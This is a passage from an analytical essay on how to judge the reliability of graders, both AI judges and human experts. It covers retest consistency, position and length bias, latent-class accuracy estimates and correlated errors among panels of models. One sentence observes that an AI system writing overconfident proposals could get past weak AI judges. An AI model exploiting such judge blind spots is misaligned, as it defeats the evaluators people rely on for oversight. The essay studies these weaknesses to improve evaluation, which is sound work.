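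The clearest recent evidence comes from AI judges, because researchers can retest them thousands of times at little cost. A model that handles each request separately also has no record of its earlier verdict, which avoids the problem that complicated the study of pilots.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 AI judges from nine companies and collected about 541,000 judgments. In each comparison, the judge read two responses to the same prompt and decided which was better. Norman and colleagues repeated the comparisons three to five times to measure retest reliability, and showed every pair in both orders to measure position bias. A judge that ignores the order will choose the response shown first exactly half the time, and position bias is how far a judge's actual rate is from half.

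Of the sixteen judges given both tests, two combined a retest reliability above 0.95 with a position bias above 0.10. Qwen 3 8B had a reliability of 0.992 and a bias of 0.192, and Gemini 2.5 Flash had 0.988 and 0.125. If every verdict names a winner, Qwen's bias means that it chose the same position in about 69% of comparisons. Yet if we treat its reliability as a kappa, its score on the categorical version of the CWS index is 1 / (1 − 0.992), or 125.

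Of the 21 judges, Qwen 3 8B had the highest retest reliability. But on 350 comparisons with objectively correct answers, its kappa with those answers was only 0.289, the third lowest. Gemini 2.5 Flash was in the middle with 0.578.

Two cases out of sixteen show that a grader can be consistent and discriminating yet wrong, but not that this is typical. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 had almost no position bias (0.002 and 0.004). Norman and colleagues also found no judge like Grader E. For all 21 judges, the correlation between the verdict and the difference in length was below 0.011.

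Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, added harmless filler to responses and found more sensitivity to length. Their measure of this bias was 0.547 for the weakest of eight judges and about 0.13 even for the MiniMax models, which were among the better judges. The two studies used different models and prompts, so the comparison is loose, but changing the length of responses directly may reveal a bias that a correlation across ordinary responses misses.

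Stronger judges were also less sensitive to the order of the responses. Swapping the two responses changed 32% of the weakest judge's verdicts and 12% to 15% of the MiniMax models' verdicts. Across the eight judges, the correlation between accuracy and the percentage of verdicts changed was −0.96.

The weakest judge, Qwen3-1.7B, is a nearly pure example of a consistent but inaccurate grader. It was right on 46.3% of 419 deliberately tricky comparisons, slightly worse than guessing, though the difference could be chance. When Yang and colleagues sampled its verdict five times and took the majority, accuracy rose only to 48.2%. Errors in repeated samples from the Qwen3 models had correlations of 0.94 to 0.97, so extra votes mostly repeated the same mistakes.

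Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, tested scores instead of comparisons. Nine people rated 300 AI-written responses from 0 to 100, and two small, locally run models scored each response three times. LLaMA-3-8B gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the responses, and Qwen2.5-7B did so for 92.3%. The correlation with the average human rating was 0.275 for LLaMA-3-8B and 0.340 for Qwen2.5-7B. LLaMA-3-8B's scores were also 23 points higher than the human ratings on average.

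The average correlation between pairs of people was 0.967, so noise in their ratings can't explain the gap. The more repeatable model agreed less with people, but the intervals for the two correlations overlap widely, so this difference may be due to chance. Both judges are far weaker than current models, and the responses they judged came from an even weaker model. Exact repetition is also easier to achieve than a high CWS index, since it requires no discrimination.

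Disagreement between judges also shows, without any human ratings, that a grader can be consistent yet wrong, because when two judges consistently give opposite verdicts, at least one of them is consistently wrong. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that AI judges of safety were reasonably consistent with themselves but often disagreed with one another, especially about cultural sensitivity.

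Not every AI judge is so repeatable. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two judges scored responses to 29 questions fifty times each, and 44.7% of the variance in their scores was noise between repeats. With two readings, that corresponds to a CWS index of about 3.5. The study describes the other 55.3% as "reflecting genuine quality differences", which goes too far because the figure measures how much the judges' scores varied from question to question. Grader E's scores would also show a high share of this variance.

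Still, consistency is often a useful clue. *Who can we trust?* (2026) describes a method that gives each AI judge a weight without using human ratings. In two sets of texts, the weight correlated strongly (0.90 and 0.93) with how rarely a judge contradicted itself by preferring one text to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. It also correlated with how well the judge's rankings matched human ones (0.72 and 0.67), about as well as the CWS index did in the putting experiment. More consistent judges tended to be better, but finding the exceptions requires an outside standard.

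### Editing the items

A more direct test of what a grader responds to is to change one thing about an item and see whether the verdict changes. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used two kinds of edits to do this. Some changed only the surface of a sentence, so the verdict should have stayed the same. Others changed its meaning just enough that the verdict should have changed.

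They define two probabilities:

S = the probability that the verdict stays the same after an edit that does not change the correct verdict

R = the probability that the verdict changes after an edit that does change the correct verdict

They call S invariance and R construct sensitivity. (R is not the same as the sensitivity of a diagnostic test.)

The judges had to decide whether a scientific claim went further than its evidence. Suppose a small trial supports this sentence: "The drug may slow memory loss in patients with early Alzheimer's disease." Moving "in patients with early Alzheimer's disease" to the front of the sentence doesn't change its meaning. Replacing "early Alzheimer's disease" with "dementia" makes the claim too broad, and replacing "may slow" with "slows" makes it too confident.

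A language model wrote the edits, a second model from another family checked them mechanically, and judges from still other families gave the verdicts. But people decided which edits changed the correct verdict. Three annotators independently read all 478 sentence pairs without knowing which sentence had been edited, and marked which of the two, if either, claimed more than the evidence allowed. Pairs of annotators agreed 85% of the time on average. Chen and colleagues kept 246 of the 288 edits meant to change the verdict and 96 of the 190 meant to leave it unchanged.

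Harmless edits were hard to write. Early versions padded sentences with phrases like "as is well known", which add a claim. Even after Chen and colleagues had removed such phrases, the annotators couldn't agree on whether adding an explanatory clause changed a sentence's meaning. Chen and colleagues dropped both kinds of edit that lengthened sentences because they failed a standard for agreement set in advance. The remaining harmless edits changed only formatting, formality and word order, so this test would not have caught Grader E.

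A judge that changes its verdict very easily will have a high R. To compare judges fairly, Chen and colleagues asked each one for a graded score and themselves chose the cutoff between verdicts, so that every judge had an S of at least 0.90.

At those cutoffs, the seven judges had an average S of 0.945 and an average R of 0.319, so they missed about two thirds of the changes that people recognized. Since they also changed 5.5% of their verdicts after harmless edits, some of the 31.9% they seemed to catch was probably due to instability.

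All seven judges responded more to claims that had become too broad (0.383 on average) than to claims that had become too confident (0.262). Removing a cautious word such as "may" changed only 21% of verdicts. An AI system that writes overconfident proposals might therefore get past these judges quite easily.

The most sensitive judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, had an R of 0.561 and an S of 0.917. The least sensitive, Llama 4 Scout, had an R of 0.093 and an S of 0.979. When Chen and colleagues showed the judges the same sentence again, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave exactly the same grade 41% of the time and Llama 4 Scout 97%. A test of exact repetition would have ranked Llama 4 Scout far above Claude Haiku 4.5, even though Llama 4 Scout missed nine changes in ten and Claude Haiku 4.5 caught more than half. Claude Haiku 4.5 also used more distinct grades, which makes exact repetition harder.

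A low R may understate what a judge noticed, because a judge can notice a change and still find it too small to alter the verdict. Chen and colleagues also predict that taking the majority of several votes would raise S without raising R. They have not tested this, but the tiny gain from repeated votes in Yang and colleagues' study fits their prediction.

### One number or two

Chen and colleagues argue that no single number can replace S and R. They consider two useless judges, one that never changes its verdict (S = 1, R = 0) and one that changes it after any edit (S = 0, R = 1). Averaging S and R gives both judges 0.5, which could pass if the pass mark is low.

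This argument doesn't rule out every single-number measure. The harmonic mean, 2SR / (S + R), is 0 for both useless judges, so both fail at any pass mark above zero.

A ratio in the style of the CWS index, R / (1 − S), also does reasonably well here, with R as discrimination and 1 − S as inconsistency. The judge that always changes its verdict gets 1 / 1 = 1, which is what noise would produce. The judge that never changes it gets 0 / 0, which is undefined, so it can't pass either.

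But a single number loses information. GLM-4.7 Flash had an R of 0.168 and an S of 0.979, for a ratio of 8.0. Claude Haiku 4.5's ratio was 6.8, although it caught more than three times as many real changes. GLM-4.7 Flash had the higher ratio because it changed its verdict after two of the 96 harmless edits, while Claude Haiku 4.5 did so after eight. A foundation worried about missing bad proposals would prefer Claude Haiku 4.5, but would need both R and S to see why.

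The choice of items is a more serious problem for the ordinary CWS index than its reduction to one number. The repeats are identical copies, so a grader who is swayed by formatting will still give each copy the same score. The different items vary in many ways at once, so the analyst can't tell which difference the grader responded to. The analyst could fix much of this, while still reporting a ratio, by using reworded copies as the repeats and pairs that differ only in merit as the different items.

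Even then, a bad grader like D, who approves the worse version and rejects the better one, would get full marks, because R counts any change of verdict, including one in the wrong direction. The analyst can easily correct this by using the annotators' labels to count only changes in the direction they chose. The table shows what we should expect from each of the five graders.

| Grader | CWS index | Score stays the same after rewording | Score changes when merit changes | Change is in the right direction |
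|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, accurate | High | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B, nearly always gives a 6 | About 1 | Yes | Rarely | Rarely |
| C, random | About 1 or less | No | Yes | Half the time |
| D, reversed | High | Yes | Yes | No |
| E, scores length | High | Only if the length stays the same | Only if the length changes | By luck |

This test requires much less knowledge than scoring a grader against correct answers. The foundation only has to know that deleting the control group makes a proposal worse, not whether the proposal deserves a 60 or an 80.

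### From AI judges to people

The arithmetic of the reversed grader applies to both people and machines, because the formulas use only the scores. The percentages from the AI studies may not apply to people.

An AI judge's consistency depends partly on its temperature setting. Norman and colleagues cite earlier studies in which models repeated their verdicts more than 95% of the time at temperature 0, where they choose the most probable output, but as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1. An operator can therefore make a judge look much more consistent without improving its knowledge. People have no such setting, so to repeat their scores they must either remember them or apply some rule. A person's consistency is therefore somewhat more informative than a model's if memory can't explain it, but the person's rule may still be a bad one.

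People are also less consistent. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) reports that human annotators who saw some questions twice gave the same answer 82% of the time, with a weighted kappa of 0.69. (A weighted kappa counts near misses as smaller disagreements.) The corresponding ratio is 1 / (1 − 0.69), or about 3.2, compared with 125 for Qwen 3 8B. The tasks were different, so this isn't a fair comparison, but anyone who chose graders by this ratio would choose the position-biased model over the people.

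Those annotators also show that fairly consistent people can apply very different standards. When five of them judged whether 30 outputs stayed within the scope of the task, one marked a single output as below target and another marked 13. These two disagreed on at least 12 outputs, so between them they made at least 12 errors. They disagreed mainly because they interpreted the instructions differently, and repeating the questions would not have revealed this.

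Human judgments may also depend on surface features. Chen and colleagues trained simple programs to predict which of two AI responses people would vote for, using features such as length, punctuation and short strings of letters. The programs matched 67.4% of the votes, compared with 50% for guessing. Chen and colleagues say they can't tell whether people prefer longer answers whatever the content or whether the longer answers were better. In either case, a judge like Grader E could agree with many human votes without understanding any of the responses.

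The R of 0.319 should not be applied to people. The annotators recognized most of the changes, but they saw both versions side by side, and their majority opinion defined which changes counted. A neurologist who reads only the overconfident version of a proposal, without the cautious one, might miss the problem as often as the AI judges did. One who reads both versions a week apart may recognize the text and look for the difference, which a model cannot do if it starts afresh with each request.

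## What happens when graders make the same mistakes?

The foundation could use three agreement rates to work out how accurate neurologists X, Y and Z were because the neurologists' errors were independent. X was right 90% of the time, Y 80% and Z 70%. Now suppose that Y and Z trained at the same hospital, where they learned to overrate proposals that target amyloid and underrate the rest. Amyloid is the protein that forms plaques in the brains of Alzheimer's patients. Y and Z are as accurate as before, but they now tend to misjudge the same proposals.

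With independent errors, Y and Z would both be wrong about 6% of the proposals (0.2 × 0.3). Suppose the shared bias raises this to 15%. They are then both right about 65%, so their agreement rises from 62% to 80%. X doesn't share the bias and still agrees with Y on 74% of the proposals and with Z on 66%. The equations become

xy = 0.48

xz = 0.32

yz = 2 × 0.80 − 1 = 0.60

x² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.60 = 0.256

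This makes x about 0.51, y 0.95 and z 0.63, so the estimated accuracies are 75% for X, 97% for Y and 82% for Z, which puts X last even though X is the best grader.

The formula assumes that two graders agree more often than chance only because both can tell good proposals from bad. It therefore treats the errors that Y and Z share as shared knowledge, which makes both look excellent. X looks poor because X often disagrees with them. Simple consensus scoring also underrates X, who agrees with the other two on 70% of the proposals on average, compared with 77% for Y and 73% for Z.

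A small increase in shared errors can change the ranking. With three graders, the formula puts Y above X whenever Z agrees more often with Y than with X. This happens once Y and Z agree on more than 66% of the proposals, which means they are both wrong on more than 8% instead of 6%. In a batch of forty, that two-point difference is less than one proposal. X falls to last place when Y and Z are both wrong on more than 12%.

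The estimates would also make the foundation far too confident in some verdicts.

| Votes | Share of proposals | Majority is actually right | Majority is right according to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 60% | 97.5% | 99.8% |
| Y and Z outvote X | 20% | 32.5% | 98% |
| X and Z outvote Y | 6% | 75% | 26% |
| X and Y outvote Z | 14% | 96% | 96% |

When Y and Z outvote X, they are usually wrong, but the model assigns them a 98% chance of being right. Its estimate of Y's accuracy is so high that its answer always matches Y's, and is therefore right 80% of the time. An ordinary majority vote would be right 83% of the time, and X alone 90%.

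### Why estimated error rates are usually too low

A latent-class model sorts items into the hidden classes that best explain the graders' verdicts. The analyst then assumes that these classes are "promising" and "unpromising", but the classes reflect whatever the graders have in common, and merit may be only part of that.

Suppose 40% of a batch of proposals is promising, 40% is plainly weak, and 20% is stylish but unworkable. Several neurologists each approve 90% of the promising proposals, 10% of the plainly weak ones, and 90% of the stylish ones, which they mistake for promising. Because the neurologists grade stylish and promising proposals the same way, the model puts both in one class. It estimates that 60% of the batch is promising and that each neurologist wrongly approves 10% of the bad proposals. But a third of the bad proposals are stylish, so each neurologist's actual false-positive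 rate is 2/3 × 10% + 1/3 × 90%, or 37%.

John Uebersax published the general result in 1988, and Spencer (2008), in *When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers?*, proves and extends it. A grader's true false-positive and false-negative rates are at least as high as the estimated ones if two conditions hold:

1. The grader's estimated false-positive and false-negative rates add up to no more than 1, so the grader is no worse than chance at telling the hidden classes apart.
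2. Once we know an item's hidden class, its true category tells us nothing more about the graders' verdicts.

The proof uses the same kind of average as the example. Some truly bad items are in the negative hidden class, where the grader approves them at the estimated false-positive rate. The rest are in the positive class, where the grader approves them at a rate of 1 minus the estimated false-negative rate. The first condition makes the rate in the positive class at least as high as the rate in the negative class, so the average of the two is at least the estimated false-positive rate.

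X breaks the second condition. Even among proposals that the model puts in the same class, X is more likely to approve the good ones. The model therefore estimates X's error rate at 25% when it is actually 10%, and it underestimates the error rates of Y and Z.

Spencer's extension covers models in which error rates vary from case to case, for example with the strength of the evidence in a trial. The true error rate can then be lower than the estimate, but an analyst can use the data to calculate the maximum difference.

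Spencer also gives two examples in which researchers knew the truth. In the first, 666 people took three tests for hearing impairment. The table compares the estimated error rates with the true ones.

| Hearing test | False positives, estimated | False positives, true | False negatives, estimated | False negatives, true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.9% | 40.1% | 15.9% | 33.6% |
| 2 | 13.3% | 36.0% | 23.8% | 37.5% |
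| 3 | 31.2% | 53.7% | 10.2% | 24.9% |

All six estimates are too low, most of them by half or more. The model also estimated that 54% of people had impaired hearing, when the actual share was 42%.

In the second example, Kreuter, Yan and Tourangeau asked 954 graduates of the University of Maryland three differently worded questions about whether they had ever received a poor or failing grade, then checked the answers against university records. The model estimated that 2.1%, 45.1% and 1.2% of the graduates with such a grade had failed to report it on the three questions. The actual rates, according to the records, were 26.2%, 59.0% and 25.0%. A graduate who had forgotten a bad grade, or preferred to hide it, would probably fail to report it however the question was worded. The estimated false-positive rates were close to the true ones, though one was slightly too high (3.2% instead of 2.9%),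 possibly by chance.

Both examples are more encouraging about rankings. If we again measure skill as sensitivity + specificity − 1, the second condition implies that

True skill = estimated skill × c

where c is the share of truly positive items that are in the positive hidden class, minus the share of truly negative items that are in it. This factor is the same for every grader. In the survey, the estimated skills of the three questions were 0.95, 0.54 and 0.96, and the true ones were 0.71, 0.39 and 0.72, about three quarters as large each time. The true skills of the hearing tests were between 37% and 42% of the estimates. That left the worst test in last place, although the two best, which were almost equally good, swapped places.

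So a mistake that all graders share makes them all look better but leaves their ranking roughly the same, while a mistake that only some of them share can reverse the ranking. The first kind is the greater danger if the foundation wants to know whether any of its neurologists is good enough to rely on, while the second matters more if it wants to pick the best one.

### Good fit doesn't rescue the estimates

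The model is wrong when Y and Z share a bias, but it still reproduces the frequency of every voting pattern exactly. The votes are equally compatible with accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70% plus a shared bias, and with accuracies of 75%, 97% and 82% without one, so reading more proposals would not help to decide between them. The model also fits the stylish proposals perfectly, no matter how many neurologists read them.

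With four or more graders, shared errors can make the model fit less well, and analysts often test for this. Van Smeden, Oberski and colleagues (2016), in *Problems in detecting misfit of latent class models in diagnostic research*, simulated such tests in settings based on three real studies. At sample sizes typical of diagnostic research, the tests often missed violations of independence large enough to matter.

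Spencer divides the error in an estimated error rate into three parts. The first is sampling error, which shrinks as the number of items grows. The second comes from faults in the model or in how researchers chose the items. The third, which Spencer calls invalidity, is the gap between the hidden class and the category the user cares about. The stylish proposals cause only invalidity, and the foundation would need information from outside the votes to discover it.

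### Models that allow for shared errors

The usual reply to these criticisms is to include the shared errors in the model. One way is to give every item a second hidden property, such as how far a patient's disease has advanced, which affects several tests at once. For a patient who has the disease,

log-odds that the test detects it = a + b × s

Here s is the patient's hidden property, which follows a bell curve. The term a reflects the test's sensitivity for a typical patient, and b measures how strongly the test's result depends on s. If b is 0 for every test, the errors are independent. A similar equation describes patients without the disease.

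Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, used simulations to test when this helps. They simulated 500 patients and five tests. Four of the tests were similar, like blood tests for antibodies, and could share errors. The fifth resembled a bacterial culture, and its errors were independent of the others. They generated 1,000 datasets for each of four situations: the similar tests shared errors on infected patients, on uninfected patients, on both, or on neither.

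When the four similar tests shared errors among infected patients and the model ignored this, its estimates were worst for the culture test. It underestimated the culture test's specificity, and fewer than 15% of its 95% intervals contained the true value. Like X, the culture test looked less accurate than it was because it disagreed with tests that made the same mistakes. Models that allowed for these shared errors gave intervals that contained the true value about as often as they should.

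Allowing for these errors when there were none made the estimates at most 2% less precise, so Keddie and colleagues recommend doing so even when researchers aren't sure that errors are shared. The most general model, which allowed for shared errors in both groups of patients, gave much less precise estimates for the culture test, and between 3% and 13% of its runs failed checks on the computation.

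They also tried treating the culture test as perfect, although it missed about a third of infections. This underestimated the other tests' specificity by 10 to 20 percentage points, and was worse than wrongly assuming independence. The foundation should therefore not use its most eminent neurologist's verdicts as the answer key.

However, the simulated analyst knew which four tests might share errors. The foundation might guess that Y and Z do because they trained together, but it could easily miss a shared habit with a less obvious source. Even if it guessed correctly, it couldn't estimate the shared error with only three graders, because the ordinary model already uses all seven independent frequencies to estimate seven unknowns, and b would be an eighth.

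Even with more graders, it can be hard to tell which kind of dependence is present. Spencer says that Albert and Dodd (2004), in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models*, discuss the difficulty of identifying such models in practice. Keddie and colleagues illustrate this difficulty by reanalysing the results of five tests for melioidosis, a bacterial infection, in 320 patients with fever in Thailand. Of the models they fitted, the one that assumed independence fitted worst. Three models allowed for shared errors among infected patients, uninfected patients or both, and predicted the results almost equally well. Yet their estimates of a test's specificity differed by as much as 9 percentage points.

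### AI judges make many of the same mistakes

Many developers use panels of AI judges in the hope that different models will make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested this on multiple-choice questions. In one dataset, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. In another, with 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% expected at random. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

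Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark those of other models. The marking model overstated the accuracy of weaker models because it marked their wrong answers as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. It also understated the accuracy of stronger models because it marked their right answers as wrong on questions it had got wrong.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much independent information a panel contains. Nine AI judges from seven model families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. For each of 1,000 pairs of sentences, Kohli used the majority verdict of 100 people as the correct answer. If n judges' errors have an average correlation of r, then

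Effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

The average correlation was 0.39, so nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Adding similar judges could not raise this above 1 / 0.39, or about 2.6. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and about 94% for a simulated panel with independent errors. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Asking them to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

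The Dawid-Skene model did slightly worse than a majority vote on these items (70.7%), as it did for X, Y and Z. On another task, it did slightly better (89.5% compared with 88.7%).

People share errors too, but apparently fewer than AI models do. Kohli estimates that ten people would provide between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes on the same kinds of task. Kohli drew answers at random from the pooled answers of 100 people, so the estimate could miss habits that particular people share. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three AI models, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

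A panel can be useful even when its judges make some of the same mistakes. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 judges, each a combination of a model and instructions, to check product descriptions for online shops. Their votes were equivalent to only 2.6 independent votes, but the panel did better than any single judge. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families, so adding a new family helped more than rewording the instructions.

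How much a new family helps depends on accuracy as well as correlation. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a formula for how often two models both accept a false claim. If they accept false claims at rates p and q, and their errors have a correlation of r, then

Shared errors = p × q + r × √(p(1 − p)) × √(q(1 − q))

The same formula gives the share of proposals that Y and Z both misjudge. Their errors have a correlation of about 0.49, so the share is 0.06 + 0.09, or 15%. A lower correlation would reduce only the second term.

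Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models with two methods of reading verdicts from a model's internal activity. Pairing models from different families reduced the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 with one method, but shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% of false claims. The correlation also fell with the other method, but shared errors rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. A foundation choosing a second AI judge should therefore care at least as much about its accuracy as about who made it.

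Statistical corrections have had mixed results. In *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026) added a term for every pair of judges that measures their tendency to vote together. This tendency can differ between positive and negative items, and when it does, the amount of agreement helps to classify an item. If six judges usually vote alike on toxic comments but split on harmless ones, a lopsided vote suggests that a comment is toxic, even if most of the judges called it harmless.

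| Task | Majority vote | Weighted vote assuming independence | Model with a term for each pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a passage relevant to a question? | 80% | 82% | 90% |
| Is a comment toxic? | 69% | 72% | 79% |
| Is a summary accurate? | 60% | 61% | 68% |

The method achieved these sizable gains by learning from the votes, without seeing the correct answers. But it needed between 1,000 and 3,000 items to do so, far more than the foundation's forty proposals. Kohli is more pessimistic. In his tests, a method that weighted judges by their correlations recovered 21% of the accuracy lost to shared errors on one task but did worse than a majority vote on another. These results don't contradict Balasubramanian and colleagues' findings, because Kohli tested a different method on different tasks.

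### Catching mistakes by logic alone

Some checks don't depend on whether errors are independent. As we saw earlier, two neurologists who disagree on 40% of the proposals can't both be right 90% of the time. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) extends this reasoning to more than two categories. A program tries every possible combination of category counts in the answer key and checks whether all the judges could meet a required accuracy. If no combination allows this, at least one judge must fall short, though the program can't identify which.

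Corrada-Emmanuel's main example appears to be mistaken, however. Two graders compared 25 pairs of AI answers, choosing the first answer, the second or a tie. The paper concludes that they can't both be right more than half of the time in all three categories. But if the second grader's verdicts were all correct, then by the paper's own counts the first grader would be right on 3 of 4 items in one category, 10 of 18 in another and 3 of 3 in the last. Both graders would then be right more than half of the time in every category, so the alarm should not have gone off.

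Even a correct alarm would have nothing to detect when judges agree. In *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (2025), Corrada-Emmanuel notes that complete agreement rules out no possible combination of accuracies. In our example, Y and Z disagree on 20% of the proposals, so their error rates must add up to at least 20%, but the actual total is 50%.

Gorbett and colleagues found a way to catch some errors that go unnoticed when graders agree. They gave each model two claims of which exactly one was true, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If two models each accept both claims, they must have made the same mistake, and we can tell without knowing which claim is true. The foundation could similarly ask its neurologists whether proposal 9 is better than proposal 12, and on a different day whether proposal 12 is better than proposal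 9.

The method gives a minimum for shared errors. After Gorbett and colleagues corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, it detected 30% to 78% of the false claims that two models both accepted in their written answers, depending on the dataset. In the remaining cases, at least one model accepted the false claim and rejected the true one. If both models do this, their answers are consistent and look just like those of two models that are both right. Y and Z would usually pass the test too, because someone who always prefers proposals about amyloid will prefer the same one however the question is asked.

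### When graders apply different standards

So far, every proposal has been either good or bad. But competent neurologists may disagree about what makes a proposal good. Suppose L and M think a good proposal should rest on a plausible biological mechanism, while N cares about whether patients would notice a benefit. Each neurologist applies their own standard correctly 90% of the time. Half of the proposals meet each standard, and 60% meet both or neither.

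L and M then agree on 82% of the proposals, and N agrees with each of them on 56.4%. With the same equations as before,

lm = 0.64

ln = mn = 0.128

l² = 0.64 × 0.128 / 0.128 = 0.64

So l and m are 0.8, and n is 0.128 / 0.8 = 0.16. The model estimates that L and M are right 90% of the time and N 58%, barely better than a coin toss. But these estimates depend on which school has more members on the panel. If the foundation replaced L with someone who shared N's standard, the model would estimate that N is right 90% of the time and M 58%.

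Repeated scoring doesn't have this problem. If each neurologist's errors are independent from one reading to the next, all three will repeat 82% of their verdicts and have the same CWS index. The foundation should talk to a grader from a minority school who scores well on repeated items but poorly on agreement before dismissing them.

With two neurologists from each school, the disagreement would be easier to see. If all four shared a single standard, multiplying the skill products within the two pairs would give the same result as multiplying the products across them. But the first is 0.64 × 0.64 = 0.41 and the second is 0.128 × 0.128 = 0.016. Given enough proposals, the analyst would notice that one answer key doesn't fit. However, two hospitals that each taught their own mistake could produce the same pattern. To tell a different standard from a shared mistake, the foundation would have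 to ask the neurologists for their reasons.

Criminal trials have a similar ambiguity. In Spencer's example, a defendant committed the crime, but the evidence is too weak to prove it. The correct verdict is guilty if verdicts should reflect what happened, and not guilty if they should reflect what the prosecution proved. A latent-class model of 271 trials, which used judges' and juries' verdicts and their ratings of the evidence, estimated that juries convicted 25% of the defendants they should have acquitted. Spencer argues that this estimate is probably too low under either meaning of "correct", though the trials were not a random sample.

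Legitimate disagreement could also explain some of the errors that AI judges share, but it can't be the main reason they fail together. Kohli concedes that the majority answer of 100 people may be only the most popular reading of an ambiguous sentence, and deliberately included many items on which people disagreed. But on the 179 items where at least 80 of the 100 people gave the same answer, the nine judges were still worth only 2.7 effective votes.

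## What is known about the people who grade AI outputs?

Researchers who hire experts to grade AI outputs usually report how often the experts agreed with one another, but seldom report whether an expert would give the same output the same grade twice. Five evaluations from 2025 and 2026 illustrate this.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) came closest to the foundation's problem. It asked AI safety researchers to score research proposals written by an AI model. HealthBench, OpenAI's 2025 test of medical chatbots, contains physicians' verdicts on whether a chatbot's reply met a given criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reanalyzed those verdicts. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) had professionals compare AI work with human work from their own occupation, without telling them which was which.

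In *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science*, Dorm and Vesterbacka (2026) asked biomedical experts which required facts an AI system's answers stated. Dorm and Vesterbacka work for the company that makes the search tool they evaluated. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) had experts rate supportive replies to people with personal problems. People wrote those replies, so the study bears on AI outputs only indirectly.

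| Evaluation | Graders | Items | Agreement between graders | Same grader, same item twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baig and colleagues | 10 AI safety researchers, four per proposal | 135 proposals, scored 1 to 5 | Same preference between two proposals 53% of the time | Only after a discussion with another grader |
| Borgohain and Mariathas | 186 physicians, usually two per case | 29,511 cases, marked met or not met | Split verdict on 22.5% of cases | No |
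| Patwardhan and colleagues | Professionals from 44 occupations, three per output | AI work on 220 tasks | 70.8%, with partial credit for ties | Not in the agreement figures |
| Dorm and Vesterbacka | Three biomedical experts | 154 required facts, checked in answers to 22 questions | Average kappa of 0.48 | Planned, but no result given |
| Kumar and colleagues | Three communication experts | 200 conversations, 21 kinds of rating | Median weighted kappa of 0.58 | No |

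The agreement percentages are hard to compare because the amount of agreement expected by chance differs between studies. Physicians marked 77% of the HealthBench verdicts as met, and two people marking at random at that rate would agree about 65% of the time. The physicians agreed about 78% of the time, which corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.37. In GDPval, random graders would agree 50% of the time if they never called a tie, and 56% if they used win, tie and loss equally often. Correcting the observed 70.8% for chance gives between 0.34 and 0.42. The safety researchers' 53% is barely above the 50% expected by chance. If they were all equally accurate and their errors were independent, each would be right about 62% of the time.

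Baig and colleagues built their benchmark from a subset of the judgments on which researchers agreed much more often. They had researchers discuss their scores in pairs and revise them, then compared the result with the scores of two researchers who had taken no part in that discussion. Agreement over all judgments fell from 53% to 49%. It reached 68% only when they kept just the judgments in which a researcher reported strong confidence, about a fifth of the total. Restricting the benchmark further, to pairs of proposals at least two points apart, raised it to 77%. The 77% therefore describes how well researchers agree on proposals that one of them found easy to separate. A foundation that has to score all forty proposals should expect agreement closer to 53%.

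Some studies report the reliability of a panel's average score, which can look respectable even when individual graders hardly agree. If one grader's scores have a reliability of r, the average of k graders has a reliability of

Reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

In *Anesthesiologists' Assessment of the Correctness, Completeness, and Coherence of ChatGPT Answers*, 26 anesthesiologists rated answers to patients' questions. Their average rating had a reliability of 0.59 to 0.66, which implies 0.05 to 0.07 for a single anesthesiologist. *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025) reports a reliability of 0.20 for a single expert rating counseling sessions by AI systems, and 0.79 for the average of fifteen. *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026) reports higher single-rater reliability, 0.49 to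 0.55, for people rating AI interpretations of spoken remarks.

The anesthesiologists' very low figure may partly reflect a narrow range of quality, since few of them rated any answer as poor.

### Three pairs of graders with the same kappa

Suppose two neurologists each call half of the proposals promising, and their kappa is 0.48, the average among Dorm and Vesterbacka's experts. They agree on 74% of the proposals. Both may be right 85% of the time, or one may be right 98% of the time and the other 75%. Or they may use different standards, which each applies correctly 99% of the time, but which give the same verdict on only three quarters of the proposals.

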